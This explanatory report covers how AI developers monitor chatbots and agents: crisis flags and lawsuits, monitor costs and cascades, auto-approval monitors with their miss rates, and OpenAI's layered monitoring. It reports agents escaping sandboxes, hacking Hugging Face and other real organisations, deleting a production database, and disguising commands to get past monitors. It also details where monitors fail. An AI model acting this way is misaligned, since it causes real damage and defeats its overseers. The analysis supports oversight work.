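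OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes the newest measure, which addresses risks that emerge over time. In rare, high-risk situations, a specially trained model writes "safety summaries", which are short factual notes about earlier conversations. ChatGPT can use them later to recognise when a request that looks harmless has a more worrying meaning. The request to decline invitations raises the same problem, but OpenAI currently uses the summaries only for risks of self-harm and harm to others, so the user in the example would not get one.

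In OpenAI's tests of long single conversations, its May updates improved the rate of safe responses by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. In tests across several conversations with GPT-5.5 Instant, the gains were 39% and 52%, respectively. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so an improvement of 50% could mean a rise from 60% to 90% or from 20% to 30%, which would leave 10% or 70% of responses unsafe. The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but only 4.34 for factual accuracy. An error could matter a great deal, because a summary affects how ChatGPT treats the person in later conversations.

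### Responding to a flag

How a developer should respond to a flag depends on how often flags are wrong. When 500 messages in a million show signs of suicidal thinking, and a classifier catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.5% of all others, only about 8% of its flags are correct. The developer can therefore automate only responses that do little harm when the flag is wrong, which rules out automatically phoning someone's family.

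The mildest responses stay inside the conversation. ChatGPT suggests breaks during long sessions and refers people who express suicidal intent to a crisis line, such as 988 in the United States or Samaritans in the United Kingdom. Since 2025, OpenAI has also moved sensitive conversations to safer models. A user flagged by mistake may get a more cautious answer than they needed. Someone who is in danger gets a better reply, but nobody else learns about the danger.

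Ending the chat stops the model from doing further harm, but it can leave a distressed person alone, and they can start another chat. Ending the chat makes more sense when the person is using the model to plan harm to others. OpenAI bans accounts in such cases and tries to stop the same person from opening new ones.

More serious responses require human judgement. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says that trained reviewers examine a flagged conversation, its context and the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or refer the case for deeper investigation. If they find an imminent and credible risk to others, OpenAI notifies the police. In August 2025, OpenAI was not referring self-harm cases to the police because it considered ChatGPT conversations uniquely private.

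For self-harm, OpenAI can notify someone close to the user instead. Parents who have linked their account to a teenager's may receive an alert if the system and human reviewers find signs of acute distress. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an opt-in version for adults. The user names another adult, who must accept within a week. If the automated system detects a serious concern about self-harm, ChatGPT first tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with that person. A small team then reviews the case, aiming to finish in under an hour. If the reviewers share the concern, the contact receives a brief message that gives the general reason and asks them to check in with the user.

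This arrangement gives the user a lot of control, but it covers only people who have set it up. Someone who has withdrawn from friends and family, like the user in the example, may have nobody to name. The one-hour target is also a long time in an emergency, and OpenAI doesn't say how often its reviewers meet it.

### When a flag leads to nothing

A monitor helps only if a person or an automated system acts on its flags. If it detects 90% of dangerous situations, reviewers reach 80% of those in time, and their response helps in half of the cases they reach, the system helps in 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 36% of dangerous situations. A perfect detector would raise that only to 40%.

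The best-known allegation that a company detected a risk but did not respond concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August. According to Orlins's summary of the complaint in *Objection*, a newsletter by a public defender, they allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%, yet the conversations continued. They also allege that his use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to a few hundred in April, while the share about self-harm grew tenfold.

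If the confidence scores were accurate, at least about 100 of the flagged messages were about self-harm (23 × 0.9 + 158 × 0.5). On the parents' account, then, detection mostly worked, and the rise in both the number of chats and the share about self-harm was a further warning, visible only across multiple messages. Outsiders can't fully check this account because the chat logs in OpenAI's filing are sealed.

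OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. Thubron, in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*, reports that the company blames his misuse of ChatGPT, points to terms that forbid users from seeking advice on self-harm, and argues that the complaint quotes the logs selectively. According to Orlins, OpenAI also argues that ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources more than 100 times and that he got around its safeguards by claiming to be building a character for a story. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT as it was programmed to work.

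If OpenAI's account is correct, those referrals were a response, so the dispute is partly about whether a system should keep repeating the same response when warning signs continue. A developer could instead require a stronger response, such as human review, after a certain number of flags.

OpenAI's legal responsibility was still an open question on 1 December 2026, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* (2026). At the end of January, a San Francisco judge coordinated the Raine case with 12 others so that they can share evidence and legal questions, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). In August, another judge approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side, as MLex reports in *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability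 cases* (2026). Eight US states filed their own suits on 14 October. The main accusation is that OpenAI made unfounded claims that its products were safe, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026).

In another case, people acted on a flag, but perhaps not strongly enough. NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety in Canadian mass shooting* (2026) reports on the school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. Eight months earlier, OpenAI's systems had flagged the alleged shooter's account for planning gun violence. OpenAI closed the account but didn't tell the police. The user opened a second account, which the company says it discovered only after the shooting.

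Victims and their families allege that OpenAI's investigators had found a credible threat and recommended telling the police, but that the company's public-relations side overruled them. OpenAI denies that public relations played any part in the decision or that the executive the plaintiffs accuse was involved. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has apologised for not alerting the police. In September 2026, the company asked the court to dismiss the first seven lawsuits, arguing that a court in British Columbia should hear them. Whichever account is right, the automated system had worked, so better detection in June 2025 would not by itself have changed what happened next.

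### Privacy

People tell chatbots things they might not tell anyone else. To find the 0.15% of weekly users who show explicit signs of suicidal planning, a monitor has to process everyone else's conversations too. In the earlier example with 8% precision, if reviewers opened every flagged conversation, about 11 of every 12 flagged messages they read would show no signs of suicidal thinking. People who know this may stop confiding in the chatbot. Some of them will be better off talking to a friend, but others may have nobody else, and the monitor won't be able to detect that they need help.

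One reply is that software does most of the screening, which greatly reduces how many conversations people read. OpenAI screens activity automatically and gives its reviewers limited access within secure systems, with confidentiality requirements. But a score for suicidal risk is itself sensitive information, even if nobody has opened the conversation. The running total in the example would let a developer store a single number instead of six weeks of text, but that number would still be a judgement about someone's mental state. Automated review also gives the least privacy to the people it flags, who may have more reason than other users to want it.

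When the aim is to measure how often something happens, a developer can better protect people's privacy by using de-identified data, with names and other identifying details removed. OpenAI used such data to estimate how GPT-5.4 Thinking would behave. But someone's account of their job, illness and divorce may identify them even without a name. De-identified data also can't be used to help a particular person, because the system must link the data to that person to move their conversation to a safer model or notify their contact.

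A developer can also limit when the system acts and what it shares. OpenAI keeps safety summaries for only a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns. Trusted contacts receive no chat details, and parents don't get access to their teenager's conversations. With such narrow limits, however, the monitor may miss gradual changes. If a developer deletes its notes after a month, a decline over six months can look like unrelated bad weeks. Limits can also loosen later. OpenAI may explore using similar methods for biological and cyber risks, and its criteria for contacting the police already allow for cases where the user never names a target, method or time. That flexibility makes sense for detecting real threats, but it also makes OpenAI more likely to report someone who was only venting or writing fiction.

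Consent solves part of the problem, because adults choose whether to have a trusted contact and can remove that person at any time. However, they consent only to the notification, and OpenAI's automated detection also covers people who never turned the feature on.

The Habib family's lawsuit alleges that OpenAI failed to intervene even though it could flag dangerous conversations, but other lawsuits filed in the same week accuse the company of invading users' privacy and collecting children's data without proper consent. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, objects that the only people looking at these safety systems are the ones who make money from them. An outside auditor could check whether flags lead to action, but might have to read some of the same private conversations.

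## What do monitors cost in delay, computing and human attention?

A blocking monitor delays every action it checks, and how much this slows a run depends on the agent's pace. Modgil measured a median of 1.53 seconds between actions. At that pace, a two-second check on every action would more than double the length of a run.

Checking only the riskier actions adds much less delay. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works inside a sandbox and needs approval for anything it does outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of OpenAI's internal use in which 720 of 10,000 actions needed approval. At Modgil's pace, two-second checks on that share of actions would make a run about 9% longer.

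An after-the-fact monitor avoids this wait, but the agent keeps acting until someone responds to the alert. At one action every 1.53 seconds, a 15-minute delay allows about 590 more actions (900/1.53). This estimate is probably high, because Modgil timed only 65 intervals, all with a small, fast model. If slow tests or human approvals reduced the pace to one action a minute, the same delay would allow 15 actions.

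### What can still be undone

A single action can do serious damage, so a developer also has to ask which actions someone could reverse after 15 minutes. If an agent has edited files under version control, a person can restore the old versions, but nobody can recall an email that its recipients have read. If the agent has exposed a password, its owner can change it, although someone may already have used it.

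Whether a deletion can be reversed depends on where the data is stored, although Partnership on AI lists deletion as irreversible. According to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, the founder of PocketOS, which makes car rental software, said that a coding agent had deleted the company's production database and backups in a single call. The company suffered a 30-hour outage. Tom's Hardware reports that its cloud provider, Railway, at first indicated that it could not recover the data but later restored it, apparently in full. Railway also extended its policy of delaying deletions for 48 hours. An alert after 15 minutes leaves ample time to cancel a deletion delayed that long, but if deletion is immediate, even an alert after ten seconds could be too late.

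Leaks are harder to reverse, because closing off access doesn't retrieve any copies people have made. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, mention an internal Meta agent that exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours before anyone caught it.

Blocking is most valuable when one command can affect many systems. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a long session in which the coding agent tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods, the units a computing cluster uses to run programs. It had also queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. A blocking monitor flagged the commands before they ran.

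In *Securing the future of AI agents*, Shah and Flynn (2026) describe Google DeepMind's plan to review low-risk, reversible actions after a delay and to block particularly dangerous ones. They treat time-to-response as one of the main measures of a monitoring system.

### Reading the same record many times

The amount of computing a monitor needs depends mainly on how often it reads the record of a run. Suppose a run has 200 steps of 1,000 tokens each. A monitor that reads the record once at the end processes 0.2 million tokens. If it rereads the record so far after every step, it processes 1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 200), or 20.1 million. If it does so after every 20 steps, it processes 1.1 million. In general, rereading a run of N steps of L tokens after every k steps takes Lk × m(m + 1)/2 tokens, where m = N/k is the number of readings.

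Caching reduces the computation needed to reread text. The intermediate results that a language model computes for each token depend only on that token and the text before it. If the next request begins with exactly the same text, the system can reuse the stored results and compute new ones only for what follows. The figures in the table are based on a reused token costing a tenth as much as a new one, and they exclude the monitor's instructions and written reasoning.

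| When the monitor reads the record | Tokens processed | Cost with caching, in full-price tokens | Further steps before the monitor sees a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once, at the end | 0.2 million | 0.2 million | Up to 199 |
| After every 20 steps | 1.1 million | 0.29 million | Up to 19 |
| After every step | 20.1 million | 2.19 million | None |

Under these assumptions, reading every 20 steps adds less than 50% to the cost of reading once, and a violation goes unread for at most 19 steps, or about half a minute at Modgil's pace. Reading after every step adds more than 700%, but it is necessary if the monitor has to judge every action before it happens.

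Caching works only if the beginning of the text stays the same, so the developer should add new steps at the end and put any changing instructions after them. A sliding window changes the beginning each time it drops the oldest step. In this example, rereading a 20-step window after every step would process about 3.8 million tokens, nearly all at full price. That would cost more than rereading the entire record with caching. The window becomes cheaper only in runs of more than about 370 steps.

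A monitor that checks every step rereads the agent's record each time, as the agent itself does, so a monitor of the same size does about as much reading as the agent. Partnership on AI warns that monitoring can add costs comparable to those of running the agent. To reduce them, the developer can use a smaller model as the monitor, run it less often, or screen the actions first so that the monitor reads only some of them.

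### What a cascade saves

If a cascade's cheap first check costs c₁, its expensive second check costs c₂, and the first passes on a share r of cases, the average cost per case is

C = c₁ + r·c₂

Suppose a first check runs on every case and sends a tenth of them to a second check that uses 40 times as much compute. The average compute per case is then 1 + 0.1 × 40 = 5 times that of the first check, an eighth of what running the second check on every case would use. A third check that runs on a share s of the cases reaching the second adds r·s·c₃ to the average, where r is the share of all cases that reach the second check (0.1 here) and c₃ is the third check's compute per case relative to the first's.

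When violations are rare, the share of cases sent to the second stage, r, is almost equal to the first stage's false-alarm rate, so most of the expensive checks are spent on acceptable behaviour. Raising the first stage's threshold saves money, but the violations it misses never reach the second stage. If the first stage catches a share d₁ of violations and the second confirms a share d₂ of those, the cascade catches d₁ × d₂ of all violations.

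In the system built by Zhang and colleagues, rules choose which actions a language model examines, and the results depend heavily on the quality of those rules. With tuned rules, the language model made an average of 2.33 checks per run instead of 8.15. Token use fell from 47,800 to 14,600, but detection also dropped by about nine points.

The rules were much worse value before the tuning. They reduced total token use by 29%, but almost all of the reduction was in tokens that the system was reusing anyway. New input tokens rose slightly, from 24,800 to 26,300 per run. If reused tokens cost a tenth of the full price, the untuned rules saved no money on input, though the monitor did write less. A developer who looked only at total tokens would therefore have overestimated the saving. The untuned rules also reduced the share of unsafe runs detected from 81.5% to 37.0%.

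### When nearly every alert is false

Suppose a developer monitors 10 million trajectories, of which 100 contain violations. A monitor with a 10% miss rate and a 0.1% false-alarm rate will raise 90 true alerts and about 10,000 false ones, so about 0.9% of its alerts will be correct. If a person needs ten minutes for each alert, reviewing them all takes about 1,700 hours, or most of a year's work for one person.

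A second stage that keeps 90% of the true alerts and 1% of the false ones leaves 81 true and 100 false alerts. Precision rises to 45%, and the review takes about 30 hours, but the system misses 19 violations instead of 10.

These numbers hold only if the second stage performs that well on the cases that the first stage flags. If the developer measured the second stage's error rates on ordinary trajectories, the calculation assumes that the two stages make independent errors. Among acceptable runs, the second stage must then be no more likely to flag those that the first stage flagged, and the same must hold among violations. In practice, the first stage may select the acceptable runs that look most suspicious. If the second stage kept 20% of those false alerts instead of 1%, about 2,000 would remain, and precision would be 4%.

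Snowflake, a data-software vendor that is building a detector for its own product, reported on a review of 610 sessions that the detector had flagged in internal data. It confirmed 21 as real detections, classed two as candidates, left 26 unresolved and found that 561 were authorised work. Precision was 3.4%, or at most 8% if every uncertain case was a real detection. Many of the false alerts came from security reviews, troubleshooting and permission checks, in which an authorised engineer takes the same steps as an attacker. A second monitor given only those steps would probably raise the same false alerts, and Snowflake now plans to give its system better information about who authorised what.

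Snowflake warns against reading these results as production accuracy. The results also don't include a miss rate, because the review covered only flagged sessions. A single accuracy figure, such as the 98.2% that Snowflake mentions in its plans for fast monitoring models, wouldn't help much either. In the example with 10 million trajectories, a monitor that never raised an alarm would be 99.999% accurate.

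Reviewers' time is also hard to replace. Srikumar and Nguyen compare the problem with computer security, where analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and 71% of staff in security operations centres experience burnout. When an agent that handles a bank's new customers triggers an alert, the reviewer has to know enough about banking to tell a defensible decision from a discriminatory one.

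### People as approvers

Some products use people as blocking monitors by asking them to approve each risky action. Claude Code used to do this by default. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, and the company later reported 97%. Most requests are probably harmless, so a high approval rate does not prove that users are careless. But the same users rejected 39% of Claude's plans, which suggests that they pay more attention when the decision seems to matter.

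Anthropic tested whether people notice dangerous approval requests, using 1,053 paid testers who worked on code in a prepared environment. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic monitor blocked the same commands in 937 cases (89%), regardless of how long the session had lasted.

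The company has an interest in this result, and the testers had less to lose than developers working on their own projects, but the gap is very large. The testers also added little to what the monitor caught, rejecting only six of the 116 commands it allowed. If each tester had reviewed what the monitor let through, the combined detection rate would have been 89.6%, barely higher than the monitor's alone. People might do better if the monitor left them only a few decisions to make.

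### Monitors that approve actions in products

Anthropic's monitor is part of auto mode, in which Claude Code works without asking the user to approve each action. Claude can read files and edit those inside the project without a check. A language model checks other actions, such as running shell commands and fetching web pages, unless a narrow rule permits them. The model first gives a one-word verdict, and is instructed to block if in doubt. If it flags the action, it reads the same material again and reasons before deciding. Only the final instruction differs between the two stages, so the second can reuse the first's processing of almost all the text.

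The monitor sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' results. This prevents the agent from persuading the monitor to approve an action, and keeps the monitor from reading instructions that an attacker has planted in a web page. The monitor did worse on tests when Anthropic included the explanations and results. When Anthropic instead removed the user's messages too, leaving only the tool calls, the monitor missed fewer dangerous actions but blocked actions the user had clearly requested.

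This choice limits what the monitor can determine. If the user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels a job with a particular number, the monitor cannot determine whether the agent found that number in a search or made it up. Zhang's monitor could trace a suspicious edit back to a phishing email, but this one could block the edit only on the grounds that the user never asked for it.

An agent can delegate part of its task to a second agent, which receives the instruction as if it came from a user, so everything the second agent does can look authorised. Claude Code therefore checks the instruction when the first agent sends it, and reviews the second agent's actions before the first agent receives the result.

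Anthropic tested the monitor on ordinary tool calls by its employees, on real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what a user authorised, and on artificial attempts to steal data.

| | Ordinary calls blocked (of 10,000) | Real overreach missed (of 52) | Artificial data theft missed (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-word verdict only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

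The reasoning stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but also lets through about a ninth of the real overreach that the one-word verdict caught. The 17% miss rate is the most relevant figure for everyday use and also the least certain. It comes from only 52 cases, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, it might accept "clean up the PR" (pull request, a set of proposed code changes) as permission for a force-push, which can overwrite the history of a shared project. Anthropic tried changing the monitor's instructions, but found no change that helped more than it hurt.

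A false alarm in auto mode usually leads to one retry, because the agent receives the reason for the block and looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, a person has to take over. The 20-block limit could become a problem in very long runs. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, an agent that did nothing wrong would reach it after about 5,000 calls, or roughly two hours at Modgil's pace.

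### Independent tests and later changes

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 prompts in which the user's goal was clear but the permitted scope or level of risk was not. The monitor missed 81.0% of the dangerous actions. One reason was that auto mode does not check edits inside the project, which made up 93 of the 253 actions that changed something. When the usual cleanup command was unavailable, agents often got the same effect by editing a file.

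The monitor also did badly on the 160 actions it did check, missing 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocking 31.9% of the acceptable ones. It therefore blocked dangerous actions no more often than acceptable ones, which is no better than chance. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference from Anthropic's figures to their workload, because they deliberately chose ambiguous tasks. But their result fits Anthropic's finding that the monitor's main weakness is judging how far a user's permission extends.

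Anthropic has since worked with Apollo Research, an AI safety testing company, to give the monitor more context, such as whether a code repository is public. The monitor's miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Some of those attacks came from a set that Anthropic had never seen, so fitting known cases doesn't fully explain the improvement. However, Apollo's attacks were openly malicious, so these results don't show that the monitor now handles cases where permission is unclear well.

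Two other results are weaker evidence for the monitor than they appear. Trajectory Labs, another outside tester, made 720 attempts to hijack Claude with planted instructions, and none succeeded in auto mode. But on average only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without auto mode, so the monitor had almost no successful attacks to prevent. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, though, and may have used manual approval for riskier work.

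OpenAI's equivalent for Codex, Auto-review, reviews only actions that would leave the sandbox. In the snapshot of 10,000 actions, it approved 713 of the 720 it reviewed. The agent found a safer alternative to four of the seven that Auto-review refused and stopped to ask the user about the other three, so the user was interrupted three times instead of 720.

Auto-review refused 90.3% of artificial cases of overreach and approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests that users had approved. If people approve requests without reading them, some of the remaining 0.9% may have been correct refusals, so user approval is a weak standard for counting false alarms. OpenAI's *Auto-review* lists as one limitation that the system never reviews actions that stay within the permitted boundary. Trębacz and colleagues add that a model hiding its intentions could stay inside the sandbox or make a dangerous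 request look harmless.

Without these monitors, agents often run with no check at all. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks switched off, and some Codex users had allowed every command beginning with "python", which lets an agent run almost anything. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode became the default on every plan in version 2.1.283. Anthropic has also stopped charging users on several plans for the monitor's tokens, which removes one reason to turn it off. Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems.

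### Keeping and reading the logs

An after-the-fact monitor needs a stored record, though the text alone takes up little space. If each of the 10 million trajectories in the earlier example contained 200,000 tokens of about four characters, the total would be roughly 8 terabytes, which fits on a few hard drives. Screenshots and copies of changed files would add much more. Srikumar and Nguyen argue that keeping and processing every model call, reasoning step and tool call becomes impractical for a company such as a bank. Different companies may also hold parts of the record and not share them.

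Reading the record is the larger task. The 10 million trajectories contain 2 trillion tokens. Hall and Thompson report that OpenAI raised METR's limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute during its investigation of the Hugging Face incident. Even at the higher rate, reading all the trajectories once would take about three and a half days of continuous processing.

Srikumar and Nguyen suggest sampling, as in network security, where companies may record only one in every 1,000 packets of data. This works well for measuring common behaviour but not for catching rare violations. If 100 trajectories contained violations, a random sample of one in 1,000 trajectories would have about a 10% chance of including any of them. They also suggest keeping detailed records where the stakes are high and fewer elsewhere, which avoids this problem if the developer knows in advance where serious violations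 could occur. For example, the developer would monitor an agent that checks loan applications much more closely than one that summarises meetings.

Logs also need protection from the agents they describe and from people who might misuse them. Zhang and colleagues' design stores records in a separate environment where agents can add entries but cannot read or change earlier ones. Snowflake removes sensitive data before its detector reads a session. If a final scan still finds some, the detector skips the session, which protects privacy but leaves a gap in coverage. OpenAI keeps Auto-review's transcripts on the user's computer by default. Unless another copy exists, an investigator cannot easily look for patterns across many users.

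A thorough review can cost far more than routine monitoring. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that its work on the Hugging Face incident used about $400,000 in computing credits, which METR received for free. That is roughly $300 for each of about 1,300 transcripts, although the investigators also analysed more than 70,000 messages and files. The figure excludes the work of the three investigators, who spent six days at OpenAI's offices.

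Most alerts would need much less computing than these exceptionally long transcripts. But if every alert in the earlier example cost $300 to investigate, the roughly 10,000 from the first stage would cost about $3 million, and the 181 left after the second stage would cost about $54,000.

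## What has monitoring of live agents caught, and what has it missed?

AI companies can record almost everything their own agents do, so much of the public evidence about live monitoring comes from inside these companies. In March 2026, OpenAI described how it monitors the coding agents its employees use. The monitor, GPT-5.4 Thinking, was one of its most powerful models at the time. It reviewed the full record of a session after the fact, including what the agent had seen, its tool calls and its chain of thought. The more serious cases went to a human reviewer within 30 minutes. A faster version could eventually check actions before the agent takes them, according to IT Brief Australia.

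In five months, OpenAI's system monitored tens of millions of trajectories. No real conversation triggered an alert at the highest severity, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious misalignment such as coherent scheming. About 1,000 conversations triggered alerts of moderate severity, many of them because staff were deliberately testing the system. If "tens of millions" means at least 20 million, there was at most about one moderate-severity alert per 20,000 trajectories. A release test with 3,000 cases would have about a 14% chance of including a failure that rare.

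The misbehaviour the monitor found included disguising commands to get past monitors and trying to upload files to the public internet. In one case, what was probably an automated script sent an agent hundreds of requests for the time. The agent eventually began answering with instructions of its own, including one to delete a folder that normally holds login keys. OpenAI thought this was extreme confusion more than a serious attempt to take control. In general, it found its agents too eager to work around restrictions in order to finish a task, but saw no sign that they had goals beyond the task.

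### Why the employee reports don't give a miss rate

The monitor also flagged every case that employees had reported, and found others they had not. If the reports were a random sample of all violations, this result would put an upper bound on the miss rate. With 60 reports, all flagged, the rule of three would put the miss rate below 5%.

But employees report only what they notice, and a violation that a busy programmer notices is probably easy for a monitor to detect too. Suppose the agents commit 100 violations, 40 obvious and 60 well hidden.

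| | Violations | Reported by employees | Flagged by the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 40 | 10 | 40 |
| Well hidden | 60 | 0 | 6 |
| Total | 100 | 10 | 46 |

In this example, the monitor flags all ten reported cases and finds 36 that nobody reported, as OpenAI describes, but it misses 54% of the violations.

Ecologists have the same difficulty when they estimate the size of an animal population from two rounds of trapping. They multiply the number of animals caught in each round and divide by the number caught both times. Applying this to the table gives 46 × 10 / 10 = 46 violations, less than half the true number. The method works only if animals caught in the first round are no more likely than others to be caught in the second. That condition fails here because the employees and the monitor tend to catch the same obvious cases.

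The lack of highest-severity alerts is also hard to interpret. Let p be the share of trajectories that contain serious scheming and d the share of those that the monitor detects, so true alerts occur at a rate of pd. If n independent trajectories produce no alert, the rule of three gives p < 3/(nd). With 20 million trajectories and a detection rate of 90%, scheming occurs in fewer than one in 6 million trajectories. With a detection rate of 1%, it could occur in as many as one in 67,000. Because OpenAI had found no real examples, it could measure d only on staged ones.

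### When the monitors weren't running

A monitor can detect violations only within its coverage, which is the share of a model's use that it reads. The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 took place outside that coverage.

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI had switched off many of its usual safeguards to see what the models could do, and relied on a sandbox to contain them. By then it was monitoring most of its internal coding agents and many of its training runs. But OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that these monitors did not run on the evaluations where the incident happened. METR (2026) and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, later counted about 1,200 agents that should have been working separately but were exchanging messages. About 700 of them joined the attack.

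An internal team had noticed some of this as early as late May, when it saw agents reaching the internet and using an improvised message board. In early July, the agents caused an outage in a software service inside OpenAI, and the security team rebuilt the service. The rebuild happened to erase the message board, whose significance the team hadn't understood, and the evaluations resumed. By 8 July the agents had set up a new board, and on 11 July they were running commands on Hugging Face's servers.

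Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI's first effective alert came on 19 July, eight days after the breach, from a security system that detected unusual use of login credentials. OpenAI connected the alert to the attack the next day. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that the agents did much of their work within 13 hours, so even a daily review might have come too late to prevent most of the damage.

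In August, OpenAI claimed that its current monitors would have caught the first relevant activity and alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. The claim is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. One reasoned that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and then considered the value of reaching its goal. OpenAI also ran Auto-review, its monitor for actions outside the sandbox, on some of the recorded runs and found it would have flagged many dangerous actions.

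Running the monitors would not have solved the whole problem, because OpenAI's staff had already seen warning signs in May that did not reach the people who dealt with the outage in July. OpenAI has since written clearer rules about when to escalate a concern and who can stop a run. It also now requires monitoring for all training and evaluations that involve tools and a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

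Anthropic found a similar gap when it searched the records of its own hacking evaluations after OpenAI's disclosure. A miscommunication had given the models open internet access in 141,006 cases, according to thezvi's *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things*. In three of them, a Claude model broke into a real organisation's systems. One model realised that its target was real and stopped. Another uploaded a malicious software package that outsiders downloaded 15 times.

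Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes these breaches to poor operational security, the models' motivated reasoning, and their willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The search of old records found the breaches only after the damage was done.

### OpenAI's four layers

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI described the much larger monitoring system it had built since the incident. The system is a cascade of four layers, detailed in Diario TI's *OpenAI*.

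The first layer consists of activation probes, which look for worrying patterns in the agent's activations. Anthropic also uses such probes against jailbreaks. OpenAI has tuned its probes to miss as little as possible, even if they raise many false alarms. It is still studying whether they can detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment, so it also passes on a random 5% of the traffic they don't flag.

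A language model then reviews the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool calls. It has the same context the agent had when it acted, including the tool results, which Anthropic's monitor for Claude Code doesn't receive. It can therefore check whether that context really contained an instruction or a permission.

The third layer is an investigative agent that reconstructs what happened from the full history and can run code in an isolated environment. OpenAI uses one investigator to find security problems that require someone to step in and another to find behaviour that its alignment researchers should study, even if it isn't urgent.

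For sensitive workloads, a final automated investigation compares the transcript with network logs and other technical records to determine whether to alert a person. For example, a network log can record that a program the agent started has contacted an outside server, which the transcript may leave out. The most urgent alerts go to OpenAI's security and training teams.

The random 5% is useful mainly for measuring how much the probes miss. Suppose the later layers confirm 400 violations in the traffic that the probes flagged, and five in the random sample. The sample covers a twentieth of the unflagged traffic, so the probes probably missed about 100 violations out of 500, or 20%. The sample is a better basis for an estimate than employee reports, which favour violations that are easy to notice. The estimate is still rough with only five cases, and it leaves out any violation that the later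 layers would also fail to recognise. The sample also catches few of the missed violations, since the other 95 would remain undetected.

The measurement could also add a lot of work. If the probes flag 1% of traffic, the random sample adds another 4.95%, so about five-sixths of the second layer's work comes from the sample. The total is still only about 6% of all traffic, which takes far less compute than running a language model on everything.

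According to Diario TI, OpenAI monitors models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra in every reinforcement-learning run (training in which a model learns by trial and error), every evaluation and every environment with tools. It also monitors all internal use of Codex and most work by models it considers more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking. An adapted version of the monitoring covers some customer use. By OpenAI's account, then, the kind of evaluation that led to the Hugging Face incident would now be monitored.

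### A replay and a live detection

OpenAI tested the new system by replaying the activity recorded in July with the monitors running. In the replay, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face's systems.

The system has also detected at least one real escape. In September, a model in a training run used a network misconfiguration to reach the internet. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI ended the run 2.5 hours after that, according to its own report (cited in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, Rein, 2026). OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for its most advanced models while it improved containment.

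| Case | Type of evidence | First alert | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| July attack as it happened | Live, without the misbehaviour monitors | Eight days after the breach | OpenAI began stopping the evaluations |
| July attack with the October system | Replay of recorded activity | About 30 minutes after the escape | None, since the events were over |
| September escape | Live detection | Within 15 minutes | Review after three more minutes, run ended 2.5 hours later |

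The September case is stronger evidence than the replay. OpenAI built the new system after studying the July attack for months, and in August it said it had improved its monitor's detection of the behaviour involved. A monitor should recognise an attack its developers have studied so closely. The replay is a useful check that OpenAI would catch the same attack again, but it provides less evidence about whether it would catch a new one. Diario TI also notes that no independent validation of the replay has been published.

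Unlike OpenAI's earlier replay with its long-running model, this one used recorded activity, so it can't show how the agents would have reacted to being stopped. It also doesn't test how people would have responded. If they had reacted as quickly as they did in September, they would have stopped the agents about three hours after the escape, well over a day before the breach. But this assumes they would have understood the alert, and OpenAI's staff did not fully understand the signs they saw in May.

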